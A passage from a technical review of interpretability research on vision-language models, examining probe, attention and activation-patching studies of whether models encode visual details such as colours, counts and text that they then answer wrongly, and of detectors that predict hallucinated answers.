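1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 1 − 0.225 = 0.775

At least 77.5 percent of LLaVA's errors would therefore be reporting failures. For Qwen, n is 30.0 percent and the rate after damage is about 77 percent, which gives a lower bound of 61.0 percent.

An upper bound works the same way, using pictures with everything except the object blurred to make the evidence clearer. The blurring raised detection in LLaVA only to 88.8 percent, so the upper bound is at least 95 percent and rules out very little.

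The lower bound depends on the assumption about r, which could plausibly be wrong. A visual token that encodes "traffic light" but no colour may still rank "red" above "purple" and "pink", because "traffic light" and "red" often go together. The probe would then indicate evidence of red where there was none. If it correctly found nothing in only 40 percent of such cases, the lower bound for LLaVA would drop to 1 − 0.156 / 0.40, or 61 percent.

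The noise experiments don't rule this out. At 90 percent noise, the probes found evidence in only 10.4 percent of the original errors, but noise that heavy hides the traffic light as well as its colour, which would also remove the association between them. A better check would be to turn the traffic light grey. It would remain recognisable, and any "red" the probe still found would have to come from somewhere other than the picture.

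### What the probe has that the model lacks

The prompt lists all 11 colours and tells the VLM to choose one, so the VLM and the probe both choose from a closed list. The probe still has three advantages over the VLM: the object's location, labelled examples to learn from, and the right answer to check.

The location matters most in a crowded scene. The photographs contain more than 17 objects on average, and the VLM has to find the traffic light before it can report the colour. A probe applied only inside the box skips this step, so the errors it identifies may more often be failures to find the object than failures to report a known colour. Consistent with this, raising attention to the boxed region corrected 25 percent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 percent of the others. The attention-based object probe could also undercount evidence. If the VLM attends to a shop sign instead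 of the lamp, that probe may find no object, and the evidence would count as missing even if the lamp's colour is encoded.

The probe's task is easier because it is given the right answer and only has to test whether the evidence for "red" is strong enough. A separate probe for "green" might also give a positive result for the same lamp. The error would then count as a reporting failure even if the evidence for the VLM's wrong answer were stronger. Counting only errors where the probes score the right answer above the VLM's answer would be more informative.

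The labelled examples may be especially problematic for shapes. To get a short list of answers, the researchers grouped the dataset's original labels, and put "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" under "triangular". A VLM that called a stop sign round or square would therefore be marked wrong. A probe trained on these labels can learn to classify octagons as triangular, and then find "evidence" for "triangular" that the VLM had no reason to report. Such cases would inflate the share of reporting failures. They are probably rarer for colours, though the grouping also puts beige under white and tan under brown.

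Even with these reservations, missing evidence seems unlikely to explain most of LLaVA's colour errors. A probe that tells present from absent colours with an AUROC of 0.97 finds the right colour in most of the pictures that LLaVA gets wrong, though the exact figure of 77.5 percent is much less certain.

### Counting objects

A count is harder to locate than a colour because no single patch shows the number of apples. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for the count in the hidden state of the last text token, after the VLM has processed the whole image and the question. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on artificial images of one to nine shapes on a white background.

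They trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the count the model would give. Three of the four types of probe recovered the true count with an average score above 80 percent, while the models' own answers averaged 54 percent correct on the same kinds of image. The probes could also read the true count in earlier layers than the model's answer.

However, the shapes within an image had a fixed size, so more shapes always meant more coloured area. A probe could do well by detecting how much of the image is coloured, even if the model did not represent the number of shapes. Testing the same probes on images with fewer but larger shapes would separate the two possibilities.

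El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions that the two sets of probes used, and found little overlap for the more flexible types of probe. They conclude that the true count and the reported count occupy different parts of the hidden state. The comparison needs a baseline, because two probes trained on the same labels from different starting points may also end up with different directions.

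They then tested whether the count direction affects the answer, using only InternVL2-1B. If w(c) is the probe's weight vector for the count c, they added

w(true count) − w(model's answer)

to the hidden state, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a chosen strength. On images with varied shapes and colours, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent. Two other sets of images gave gains of 6 to 8 points, and random directions did nothing or made matters worse.

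The experiment shows that the direction influences what the model says, but not that the model had counted correctly, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. Pushing the model towards "six" might make it say "six" whatever the picture contained. A useful control would be to push it towards a randomly chosen wrong number. If the model gave that number just as often, the result would be about the model's number words rather than its knowledge of the picture. Even when pushed towards the right answer, the model was still wrong more than half the time.

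Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, reached a similar view with a different method. They tested seven VLMs on simple shapes, trained classifiers on the layers of some of the best models, and traced the errors to the output step. Fine-tuning that step alone improved accuracy by up to 21 percent. Since the rest of the model stayed the same, the last hidden state must already have contained something closely related to the count. That could still be a rough representation of quantity that the output step was trained to convert into numbers.

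### Words, page layouts and charts

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked three larger VLMs yes-or-no questions, mostly about documents. They trained a linear probe at every layer of each VLM and compared the best probe with the VLM's own answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task | Example question | VLM's answers (%) | Best probe (%) |
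|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | Is the background black? | 68.0 | 92.8 |
| Words | Is the text "Spencerlan"? | 54.4 | 79.8 |
| Page layout | Is the boxed region a title? | 66.5 | 92.9 |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 63.3 | 70.5 |

These probes read the hidden state of the last token and predict the answer to the question itself, so the VLM had apparently compared the question with the picture by then. The failure therefore seems to come later than in Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, and to be closer to a true failure to report. Probes on the visual tokens scored close to 50 percent, but this is weak evidence about what those tokens encode. They come before the question, so they cannot contain a "yes" or "no" to it, and averaging them may also have blurred small details.

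Kawasaki and colleagues' choice of questions widens the gap. They kept only questions that a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered wrongly, which removed 78 percent of them. The larger model probably makes some of the same errors, so this selection would lower the accuracy of its answers more than the accuracy of a newly trained probe.

The word task may also have a shortcut. Its false questions use the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". Many of these are not real words, so a probe trained on 100,000 examples could learn to answer "no" to anything that looks misspelled, without using the picture. Running the same probe with blank images would show how much of the 79.8 percent depends on seeing the word.

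Unfamiliarity with the questions doesn't fully explain the gap. Fine-tuning all the language model's layers on each task improved the answers, but the best probe still beat them by 4 to 16 points. On charts, unlike the other tasks, the probe itself was wrong about three times in ten. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that comparisons between several parts of a figure are harder to represent in a form that a linear probe can read. It may also be that the VLM never made the comparison.

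### Detail lost or mixed up before the answer

Some errors begin in the encoder. Alghisi and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers collected pairs of images that look clearly different to people but have very similar vectors in CLIP, the encoder inside many VLMs. Many VLMs answered questions about these images wrongly. If two images have almost the same vectors, later layers have little information for telling them apart. Fu and colleagues found a similar case in object affordance, where the readout from the encoder SigLIP scored 24.8 percent, no better than guessing. They also found that when InternVL's encoder could not easily do a task, the full VLM could not do it either.

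Detail can also disappear in the connector, as Li and colleagues' attempt to rebuild the encoder's vectors suggested for LLaVA. Fu and colleagues' readouts remained largely intact after the connector, but the two findings are compatible because Fu and colleagues tested comparisons of whole objects and whole points, not small digits in a blurred photograph.

*SemVink (2025)* describes errors that could come from either the vision encoder or the language model. It tested VLMs on pictures in which a large hidden figure emerges when a person steps back or squints. The VLMs missed the figure at full size but could recognise it after the researchers shrank the image. Shrinking adds no information, so the figure was in the original pixels. The encoder may have filled its vectors with fine background detail and left out the overall shape. Or it may have encoded the shape, and the language model attended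 to the detail instead. The study's explanation draws on both possibilities, and separating them would require probing for the hidden figure at each stage.

Information can also be present but hard to tell apart from something else. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* extracts a vector for each visual concept from Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. The more two concepts' vectors overlapped, the more often the models made particular kinds of error. Steering with these vectors could make a model treat a red flower as blue, so the models do use them. The study compares the errors to the "binding problem", the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object. In a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a model might encode all four features but lose track of which shape is red. A probe that tested for each feature across the whole image would detect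 all four, and a researcher relying on it would mistake the error for a reporting failure.

### Vectors the language model cannot interpret

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that many errors arise between the encoder and the language model. The encoder may represent a concept well, and the language model may know its name, but the connector fails to link them.

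They ask when a linear connector could match every concept in one system to the same concept in the other. Let v be a concept's vector in the vision model and w its vector in the language model. A perfect linear map exists exactly when every relation of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0

also holds with the same numbers for the language vectors. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the image vectors, the same must be true among the word vectors.

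Gideoni and colleagues found that this kind of structure differs greatly between pictures and text. They collected images for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models placed the right concept among their ten closest matches more than 75 percent of the time, and vision models less than 45 percent. Similarity also differed. For example, two city photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96 while their captions had only 0.44, because one caption mentioned red buses and the other a spire at night. They conclude that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger models will not remove it.

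The theorem supports a more modest conclusion, because it concerns exact relations and real analogies hold only approximately. If a vision model uses more numbers per concept than there are concepts in the test, the vectors will usually have no exact relations, and a perfect linear map will exist for those concepts. The real concern is that this map may fail on new concepts. Many of the analogies also involve countries and capitals, and a photograph of Paris doesn't show what makes it the capital of France. Some of the difference therefore reflects how poorly pictures convey these concepts.

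More directly, a VLM failed to recognise a concept that its encoder and language model had each learned when that concept was missing from the paired images and text used to train the VLM. Existing models whose encoder and language model were better aligned also made fewer errors of several known kinds, though this is only a correlation. A probe on the visual tokens might well find such a concept, and the error would then count as a reporting failure. But better attention would not fix it if the language model cannot interpret the vectors it attends to. The remedy would be to train on pictures paired with the missing words, which fits Shahgir and colleagues' account of details that have no name.

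### Which tasks show missing evidence

The studies use different tasks with different odds of guessing correctly, so their raw scores are hard to compare. One solution is to measure how far each score gets from guessing to perfection:

(accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

The next table applies this to Fu and colleagues' averages and to Kawasaki and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

| Task | Readout or probe (%) | VLM's answers (%) |
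|---|---|---|
| Page layout | 86 | 33 |
| Colours and shapes | 86 | 36 |
| Which object is closer | 72 | 29 |
| Words | 60 | 9 |
| The same point in two views | 57 | Below guessing |
| Art style | 46 | 1 |
| Charts | 41 | 27 |
| The same part of two animals or cars | 25 | 4 |
| Parts with the same use | 11 | Below guessing |

The clearest cases of a VLM not using visual evidence it has are colours, page layout and depth, where a simple method applied to the VLM's own vectors gets most of the way to a perfect score. Veikherman and colleagues' results on colour and material fit this pattern. Matching the same point in two views is probably another case, especially with DINOv2, whose readout gets 76 percent of the way to a perfect score.

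Missing evidence is a more likely explanation for errors in reading charts and in matching parts with the same use. Even a readout with extra help often fails on these tasks, so using the vectors better would have limited benefit. However, a low score may come from a poor readout. Fu and colleagues matched parts by the similarity of their vectors, and the handles of a mug and a suitcase don't look much alike. A probe trained to recognise handles might find information that this comparison misses.

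It is hard to tell whether the visual evidence is present when a model miscounts. In simple pictures, the true count seems to be readable from the last hidden state, but coloured area could explain much of that, and the tests stop at nine objects. Few of these experiments apply to small or blurred details, where the encoder and connector are most likely to lose information. Veikherman and colleagues used photographs of ordinary scenes with objects that a person had been able to label, and those objects would seldom have included a distant traffic light a few pixels wide.

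## Predicting a wrong answer about an image before it is given

A sign that a VLM's answer will be wrong, such as blur in the picture, is different from information about the right answer.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, some damaged with noise or blur, and asked whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was present. They then trained small networks to identify the object's colour and the type of damage from different stages of the model's processing. Using Qwen3-VL's hidden states, a network identified the colour 83 percent of the time and the type of damage every time. The model's final scores for "Yes" and "No" still carried a useful warning about the image, since a network using only those scores identified the type of damage 55 percent of the time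 (guessing gives 33). They carried almost nothing about the colour, which the network identified only 16 percent of the time (guessing gives 12).

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, had already used output scores to predict bad answers from VLMs. One of their tests used photographs taken by blind people, some of which do not show what the question is about. No part of the model can encode the right answer in those cases, because it isn't in the picture. The model scores every word in its vocabulary before choosing the first word of its reply, which is usually an uninformative one such as "the". A linear probe on these scores identified unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90 for LLaVA-7B, compared with 0.75 for asking the model directly whether it could answer. The signal faded over later tokens, perhaps because the model becomes more confident as it builds on its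 own text.

Zhao and colleagues also found that vectors from CLIP, without any language model, were enough to do well on their tests. They take this as a sign of bias in the datasets, where problem questions and their images differ from ordinary ones in obvious ways.

### Three places to look for a warning

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, looked for warnings at three points before the VLM writes anything:

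- the vision encoder's output, averaged over the image
- the last visual token inside the language model
- the last token of the question, when the model has processed both the picture and the question

They asked eight VLMs 10,000 questions from six test collections. GPT-4 labelled each reply as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 97 percent of a sample. For each point, they trained a small neural network to predict the label. They tried five layers for the two kinds of token, and the table gives the best AUROC.

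| Model | Encoder | Last visual token | Last question token | Best depth for the question token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | Last layer |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Halfway |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.93 | Halfway |
| Phi4-VL | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.93 | Three-quarters |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.93 | Three-quarters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 | Three-quarters |
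| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.91 | Three-quarters |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 | First layer |

The last question token predicts wrong answers best in every model except FastVLM, where no point gives a strong signal. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that models whose wrong answers can be predicted well from the encoder, such as Qwen2.5-VL, tend to fail at perception, while others fail when they combine the picture with the question.

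A simpler explanation for the encoder scores is that the probe recognises kinds of pictures that often go with errors. It cannot predict whether a particular question will cause trouble, because the encoder processes the picture without the question. Average error rates ranged from 6 percent in one subject area to 47 percent for questions about video sequences, and a detector that used only the subject area would have an AUROC of a little over 0.6. The researchers also balanced their training and test questions by type of hallucination, not by picture, so some of the test pictures may have appeared in training.

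A probe on the question token could also rely on shortcuts. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi4-VL, it already scored 0.86 at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the picture with the question, so much of that score may come from the question's wording. The probe could also be detecting which answer the model is about to give, since two-thirds of the questions were yes-or-no. Suppose 90 percent of a model's errors are a false "yes", while 45 percent of its correct answers are "yes". A probe that detected only an upcoming "yes" would score 0.725. One could test how much of the real score depends on the picture by training a classifier on only the question and the model's answer.

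Even a probe that relies on shortcuts can be useful. At its best cut-off, the question-token probe flagged 71 percent of Gemma3-12B's hallucinated answers, and 57 percent of its flags were correct. About 11 percent of the model's answers were hallucinated, so for 1,000 questions, declining to answer the flagged ones would remove about 77 of 108 wrong answers, along with about 57 right ones. The error rate among the answers given would fall from 11 percent to less than 4 percent. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the cut-off on the test questions.

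The warning predicted errors least well on the kinds of question where errors were most common. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.86 for questions about attributes such as colour, 0.69 for questions about famous people, landmarks and general knowledge, and 0.46 for video sequences, which is slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Misread signs and labels

If a vision-language model in a car misreads "50 mph" as "60 mph", it should ideally detect that it can't read the sign. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) trained probes to detect such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, using documents, charts, street scenes and videos. The probes read the tokens of the answer, so they work after the model has written it but before a user sees it. The most accurate version trains a separate probe on each layer and combines the votes of the probes from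 the five best layers.

Yao and colleagues measured abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. The voting probes averaged 74 percent, and the best alternative, a VLM fine-tuned to judge answers, averaged 69 percent. They report the improvement as 7.6 percent, though their averages imply about 6. When the model is usually wrong, a system can score fairly well by withholding nearly every answer. On the videos, a method that did this with Qwen2.5-VL got 63 percent, compared with 74 percent for the probes.

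The signal that an answer would be wrong was usually clearest in the middle layers. Yao and colleagues think that later training to follow instructions, which mostly changes the last layers, makes the signal there less reliable.

To test whether the probes had learned a general sign of uncertainty, the researchers covered the text in the images with white boxes, added noise, asked about text that wasn't there, or made the model begin its answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure". The probes averaged 82.5 percent on these tests, usually better than on the original images. But if the model gets nearly all such questions wrong, withholding the answer is nearly always correct, so a probe that just withheld answers more often would also score higher. The tests should also include damaged images that the model can still read.

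The probes transferred less well to other real images. Those trained on Qwen2.5-VL's answers about charts, maps and web pages were right 76 percent of the time on similar images but only 54 percent on the other three collections. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed reached 68 percent on those three collections, though this method needs a few labelled examples to set a cut-off. The probes transferred better when their training data was more varied.

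### Looking at the right place

A vision-language model's attention is easy to draw as a heat map over the image. If the question is about a traffic light, a bright spot on the light can seem like a sign that the answer is right.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared the attention of vision-language models with the regions that people had marked as evidence for each answer. Early layers attended mostly to the text. Deeper layers gave the marked regions much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it, and they built a fix that highlights the attended region.

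Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether sharply focused attention predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured how widely attention spreads by its entropy:

H = −(m₁ log m₁ + m₂ log m₂ + …)

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the shares of attention that each patch of the image receives. H is 0 if one patch gets all the attention and 1.39 if four patches share it equally. The correlation between H and correctness was −0.01, and the number of separate attention clusters predicted correctness no better. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) also reports that attention hardly predicts correctness, but it uses the same method and models, so it adds little independent support.

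Part of the reason is that sharp attention means different things for different questions. In about 15 percent of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, the model's attention was focused on the relevant object. The model could attend only to a chair and still answer "No" when asked whether there was one. In about 22 percent of the correct cases, its attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

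One study measured where attention goes and the other measured how concentrated it is, but their results fit together well. If deep layers attend to the right region before both right and wrong answers, a heat map contains little that could separate them. Liu and colleagues' results are averages, however, so some of the wrong answers may still have come from attending to the wrong region.

Their word "perceive" goes further than the evidence. When a layer updates the last token, each attention head adds up information from earlier tokens:

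a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on determine how much the head takes from each token, and the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are what it takes. A heat map shows only the weights. If the visual token over the lamp encodes "traffic light" but not its colour, a weight of 0.9 on that token passes on a strong "traffic light" signal with no information about the colour. Even if the token does encode the colour, this head may not copy it. A researcher has to examine the vector as well as the weight to show that the model encoded the red.

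The models still need at least some of what they attend to. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30 percent of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8 points in LLaVA and 11 in PaliGemma. Masking a random 30 percent for comparison would show how much of the drop is specific to the high-attention patches.

Classifiers can also find patterns in attention that are not visible in a heat map. A classifier trained on LLaVA's attention at all 32 layers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. Yao and colleagues' probes on attention to the visual tokens were nearly as accurate as probes on hidden states and usually transferred better to new datasets.

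Mann and colleagues got a stronger signal from hidden states on questions about whether an object was present, with AUROCs of 0.96 for LLaVA, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL and 0.74 for PaliGemma. The LLaVA figure needs some caution because a linear probe on the model's last layer scored only 0.62, even though they recommend reading LLaVA at layer 31 of 32. On general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's output confidence did better than the hidden-state probe, scoring 0.89 against 0.80.

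A probe can correctly flag an answer as unreliable without revealing the cause of the error. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. It attended sharply to the dog but wrongly answered "No", and the probe flagged the answer. The logit lens showed "Yes" gaining strength in the early layers before the model suppressed it. PaliGemma may have encoded the collar and failed to report it. But "Yes" is also a likely answer from text alone, since many dogs wear collars, so its early rise could have come from the language prior.

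### Right answers without a picture

The detectors described so far learned from labels that count a right answer as a success, even if the model didn't use the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) show how often this could happen. They call a reply a "mirage" if it confidently describes an image the user never supplied. They asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro 200 questions about pictures without attaching any, and the models replied with mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average.

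Many answers that models give without seeing the image are correct. On six collections of questions about images and videos, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy when they got no visual input. Luck explains some of this. One collection has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally scores 70 percent on it could guess at random and still score about 50 percent, or 71 percent of its usual score. Models can also work out many answers from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, and on new questions it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists.

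A VLM might say that a traffic light is red because "red" is a common answer to such questions. If the light is red, the answer counts as correct, though the model may have encoded nothing about the light's colour. A probe trained on these correctness labels would partly learn to recognise questions that are easy to guess.

Researchers often try to remove guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method misses some of them. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when it got the question without the image and wasn't told that the image was missing.

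Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image and without being told it was missing. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three collections. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4 percent of the remaining questions about microscope images correctly, down from 61.5 percent before the filtering. The lower score understates how much the model could see. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent, so the filter probably left many questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer.

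Training can teach models to decline such questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the rate of mirages on blank or mismatched images from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent, though the trained models also declined some valid questions. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining ones came from real images that were of the right kind but weren't the ones the questions were about. Detecting that there is no picture is evidently easier than checking whether a picture supports the answer.

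### Mirages when the picture is there

A model could also ignore a picture it does receive, and its reply would look the same as one that used the picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for a difference between these cases in the hidden states of two VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

They first asked each question with and without its picture. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the picture "mirage-like". If, without the picture, the model said it could not answer, they labelled the reply with the picture "non-mirage-like". These labels are only a rough guide, because a model that says "no fracture" both times may have guessed when it had no X-ray and examined the X-ray when it had one.

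A probe could easily learn to separate the two groups by topic, so Ben-Levi and colleagues built matched pairs. They had another model rewrite each question in four ways without changing its meaning. When one version produced a mirage-like reply and another did not, they paired the two replies, which had the same picture and almost the same question. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states from the runs with the picture.

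For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier on the words and word pairs in the replies. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Questions | Ovis: probe (%) | Ovis: text only (%) | Qwen: probe (%) | Qwen: text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | 75 | 62 | 72 | 59 |
| College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 65 | 58 | 58 | 55 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA) | 68 | 67 | 57 | 45 |
| All three | 72 | 65 | 61 | 52 |

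The probes beat the text-only classifier each time, but some of the margins are small, and the Ovis result for expert medicine rests on only 18 training examples. In addition, the text-only classifier used only the replies, even though rewording the question changed the label within each pair. The probe may therefore detect how strongly a question suggests that there should be a picture, which would matter for the label but not for whether the model used the picture.

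Another kind of probe used the difference between the hidden states with and without the picture, and reached 97 percent on radiology for Ovis. This is less informative than it sounds, because the labels also come from comparing the replies with and without the picture. If one reply is a refusal and the other an answer, the hidden states are bound to differ.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model answers from the wording and ignores visual information. In a "spurious image" mirage, it builds a false representation of visual content and answers as if it had seen it. They think radiology questions mostly produce spurious images, because their wording gives few clues to the answer. They think the other two collections produce a mixture, which would make them harder for a single probe.

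To measure how much the wording helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer after the question with its probability after a bare prompt, "What is the answer?":

log P(correct answer after the question) − log P(correct answer after the bare prompt)

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on radiology and 1.20 on college subjects. The question therefore typically made the correct answer about a third less likely in radiology and more than three times as likely in the college subjects. This fits the proposal, but another result does not. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes only on questions from the other two collections that seemed to need a picture, the probes did no better. The researchers suggest that a model may find clues in a question that people would not.

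The two kinds of mirage are a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown the false visual content directly. A researcher could look for it by training a probe for "red" on hidden states from real photographs of traffic lights, then applying it when the model answers "red" with no photograph. The probe would have to read the text tokens, since there would be no visual ones, and it should detect red before the model writes the word. A positive result could still reflect the model preparing to say "red", so the researcher would also need to check for details the answer doesn't mention, such as the position of the lit lamp.

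## Changing internal states when the image contradicts expectation

If a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, a probe may still find "blue" in its hidden states, but that doesn't show the model uses this information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the problem to a scoreboard, which records a game but doesn't affect it. Activation patching, which swaps hidden states between runs, can test whether the model uses the information.

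### How activation patching works

In the version of activation patching that *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, there are three runs. The clean run uses the picture as it is. The corrupted run adds enough noise to the visual tokens to bring accuracy down to chance. The patched run repeats the corrupted one but restores one part of the network to its clean value. In each run, the researchers measure

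Δ = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

The effect of the restored part is Δ in the patched run minus Δ in the corrupted run. Suppose "blue" leads "yellow" by 4 in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 in the patched run. The effect is 3, half of the 6 points the noise removed, so the restored part carries much of the colour information the model uses.

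A patch can transfer only information present in its source run, so the choice of source run largely determines what the test can show.

### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of recoloured everyday objects, such as a blue banana, taken from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the score for the colour in the picture with the score for the colour expected from the language prior. For the banana, the crossover is the first layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow" and stays ahead at the next layer.

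They then measured how strongly each model encoded the colour change. They ran each model on the original and recoloured pictures, and took the distance between the two hidden states three-quarters of the way to the crossover. If failures came from poor vision, this distance should be smaller when "yellow" wins at the last layer. The table gives the average distance when "blue" won divided by the average when "yellow" won. The last two columns give the results of patching on 100 pictures per model.

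| Model | Crossover (% of depth) | Pictures where the prior won | Distance ratio | Flips, all tokens patched (%) | Flips, visual tokens patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36 | 59 | 1.01 | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 | 33 | 1.20 | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 | 56 | 0.81 | 73 | 73 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 22 | 1.00 | 68 | 67 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 212 | 0.96 | 63 | 51 |
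| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 137 | 1.02 | 82 | 57 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 39 | 0.96 | 84 | 84 |

The ratio was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models detect the blue equally well in both cases and make errors when weighing it against the prior.

The distance measures any difference between the two hidden states, not just colour. Linear probes give better evidence. In the seven smaller models, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network, and their confidence was about the same whichever colour the model answered with. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colours would be a better test, since theirs may have detected something else that accompanies the recolouring.

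Some of the comparisons also rest on few failures. With only 22 in LLaVA-OneVision, a moderate difference in encoding could easily go unnoticed.

A bigger problem is that many of the "failures" may not be wrong answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues classified each picture by which colour scored higher just before the reply began. InternVL2-8B followed the picture 57 percent of the time by that measure, but it was right 84 percent of the time in a later test on 293 of the pictures. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the picture's colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary just before the reply, so the models were probably about to write some other word, such as "The". These two models had the most failures or nearly the most, but they are among the least informative about real errors.

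Success here means that the final gap between the two colours' scores favours the picture. That gap therefore predicts success almost by definition, and across the seven smaller models the rank correlation was 0.85. The strength of encoding did not predict success well.

They also tested 727 pictures with reversed sizes. Those results are less reliable, because changing "bigger" to "smaller" in the question brought agreement down to about half.

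### What the patches show

For the patching test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied a model's hidden states from its run on the picture of a yellow banana into its run on the blue one, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Replacing the states of all tokens flipped 60 to 84 percent of answers from the picture's colour to the prior in the nine models tested, while replacing only the last token's state flipped 0 to 1 percent.

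The first result is almost guaranteed. Both runs use the same question, so replacing every hidden state at a layer with those from the yellow-banana run gives the later layers the same input as in that run, and they should produce the same next word. This would happen at any layer, so it doesn't show that the crossover is special. The rate is below 100 percent partly because some answers were not "blue" before the replacement.

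Patching only the visual tokens flipped 51 to 84 percent of answers, while patching only the text tokens flipped at most 2 percent. So at that layer, the colour still reaches the answer mainly through the visual tokens.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the last-token result to mean that the usual method for text models does not work on VLMs. It seems more likely that they patched too early. If the visual tokens still encode blue, later layers can copy it to the last token again and undo the patch. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, patched the last token at every layer of five VLMs, using pictures from the same collection. Patching the later layers flipped more than half of the answers. Their two runs differed in the question rather than the picture, but the result shows that last-token patching can work on VLMs.

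### Whether the wrong answers could have been corrected

None of the 900 patched runs changed an answer from the prior to the picture's colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat this as a finding about how the layer works, but the replacement states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so they could not have supplied the colour blue. The patches show that visual tokens drive the answer when a model is right, but not that the model could have used the same tokens to correct a wrong answer.

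Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, patched hidden states in three VLMs that had given wrong answers about whether an object was in a photograph. In 68 to 91 percent of these errors, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top word in at least one middle layer. Yet even at the best of these layers and token positions, replacing the hidden state corrected only 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer plays no causal role in the final one.

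The choice of replacement states weakens this conclusion. When the model wrongly answered "no", Zhang took the replacement states from another question that the model had correctly answered "no". This prevents the patch from simply importing a "yes", but it also leaves little reason to expect the patch to produce one.

The middle layers may not have encoded the right answer either. The lens showed "yes" in 95 to 100 percent of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but it showed "no" in fewer than 5 percent of cases where a model wrongly answered "yes". One would expect this if the middle layers favoured "yes" for almost any picture.

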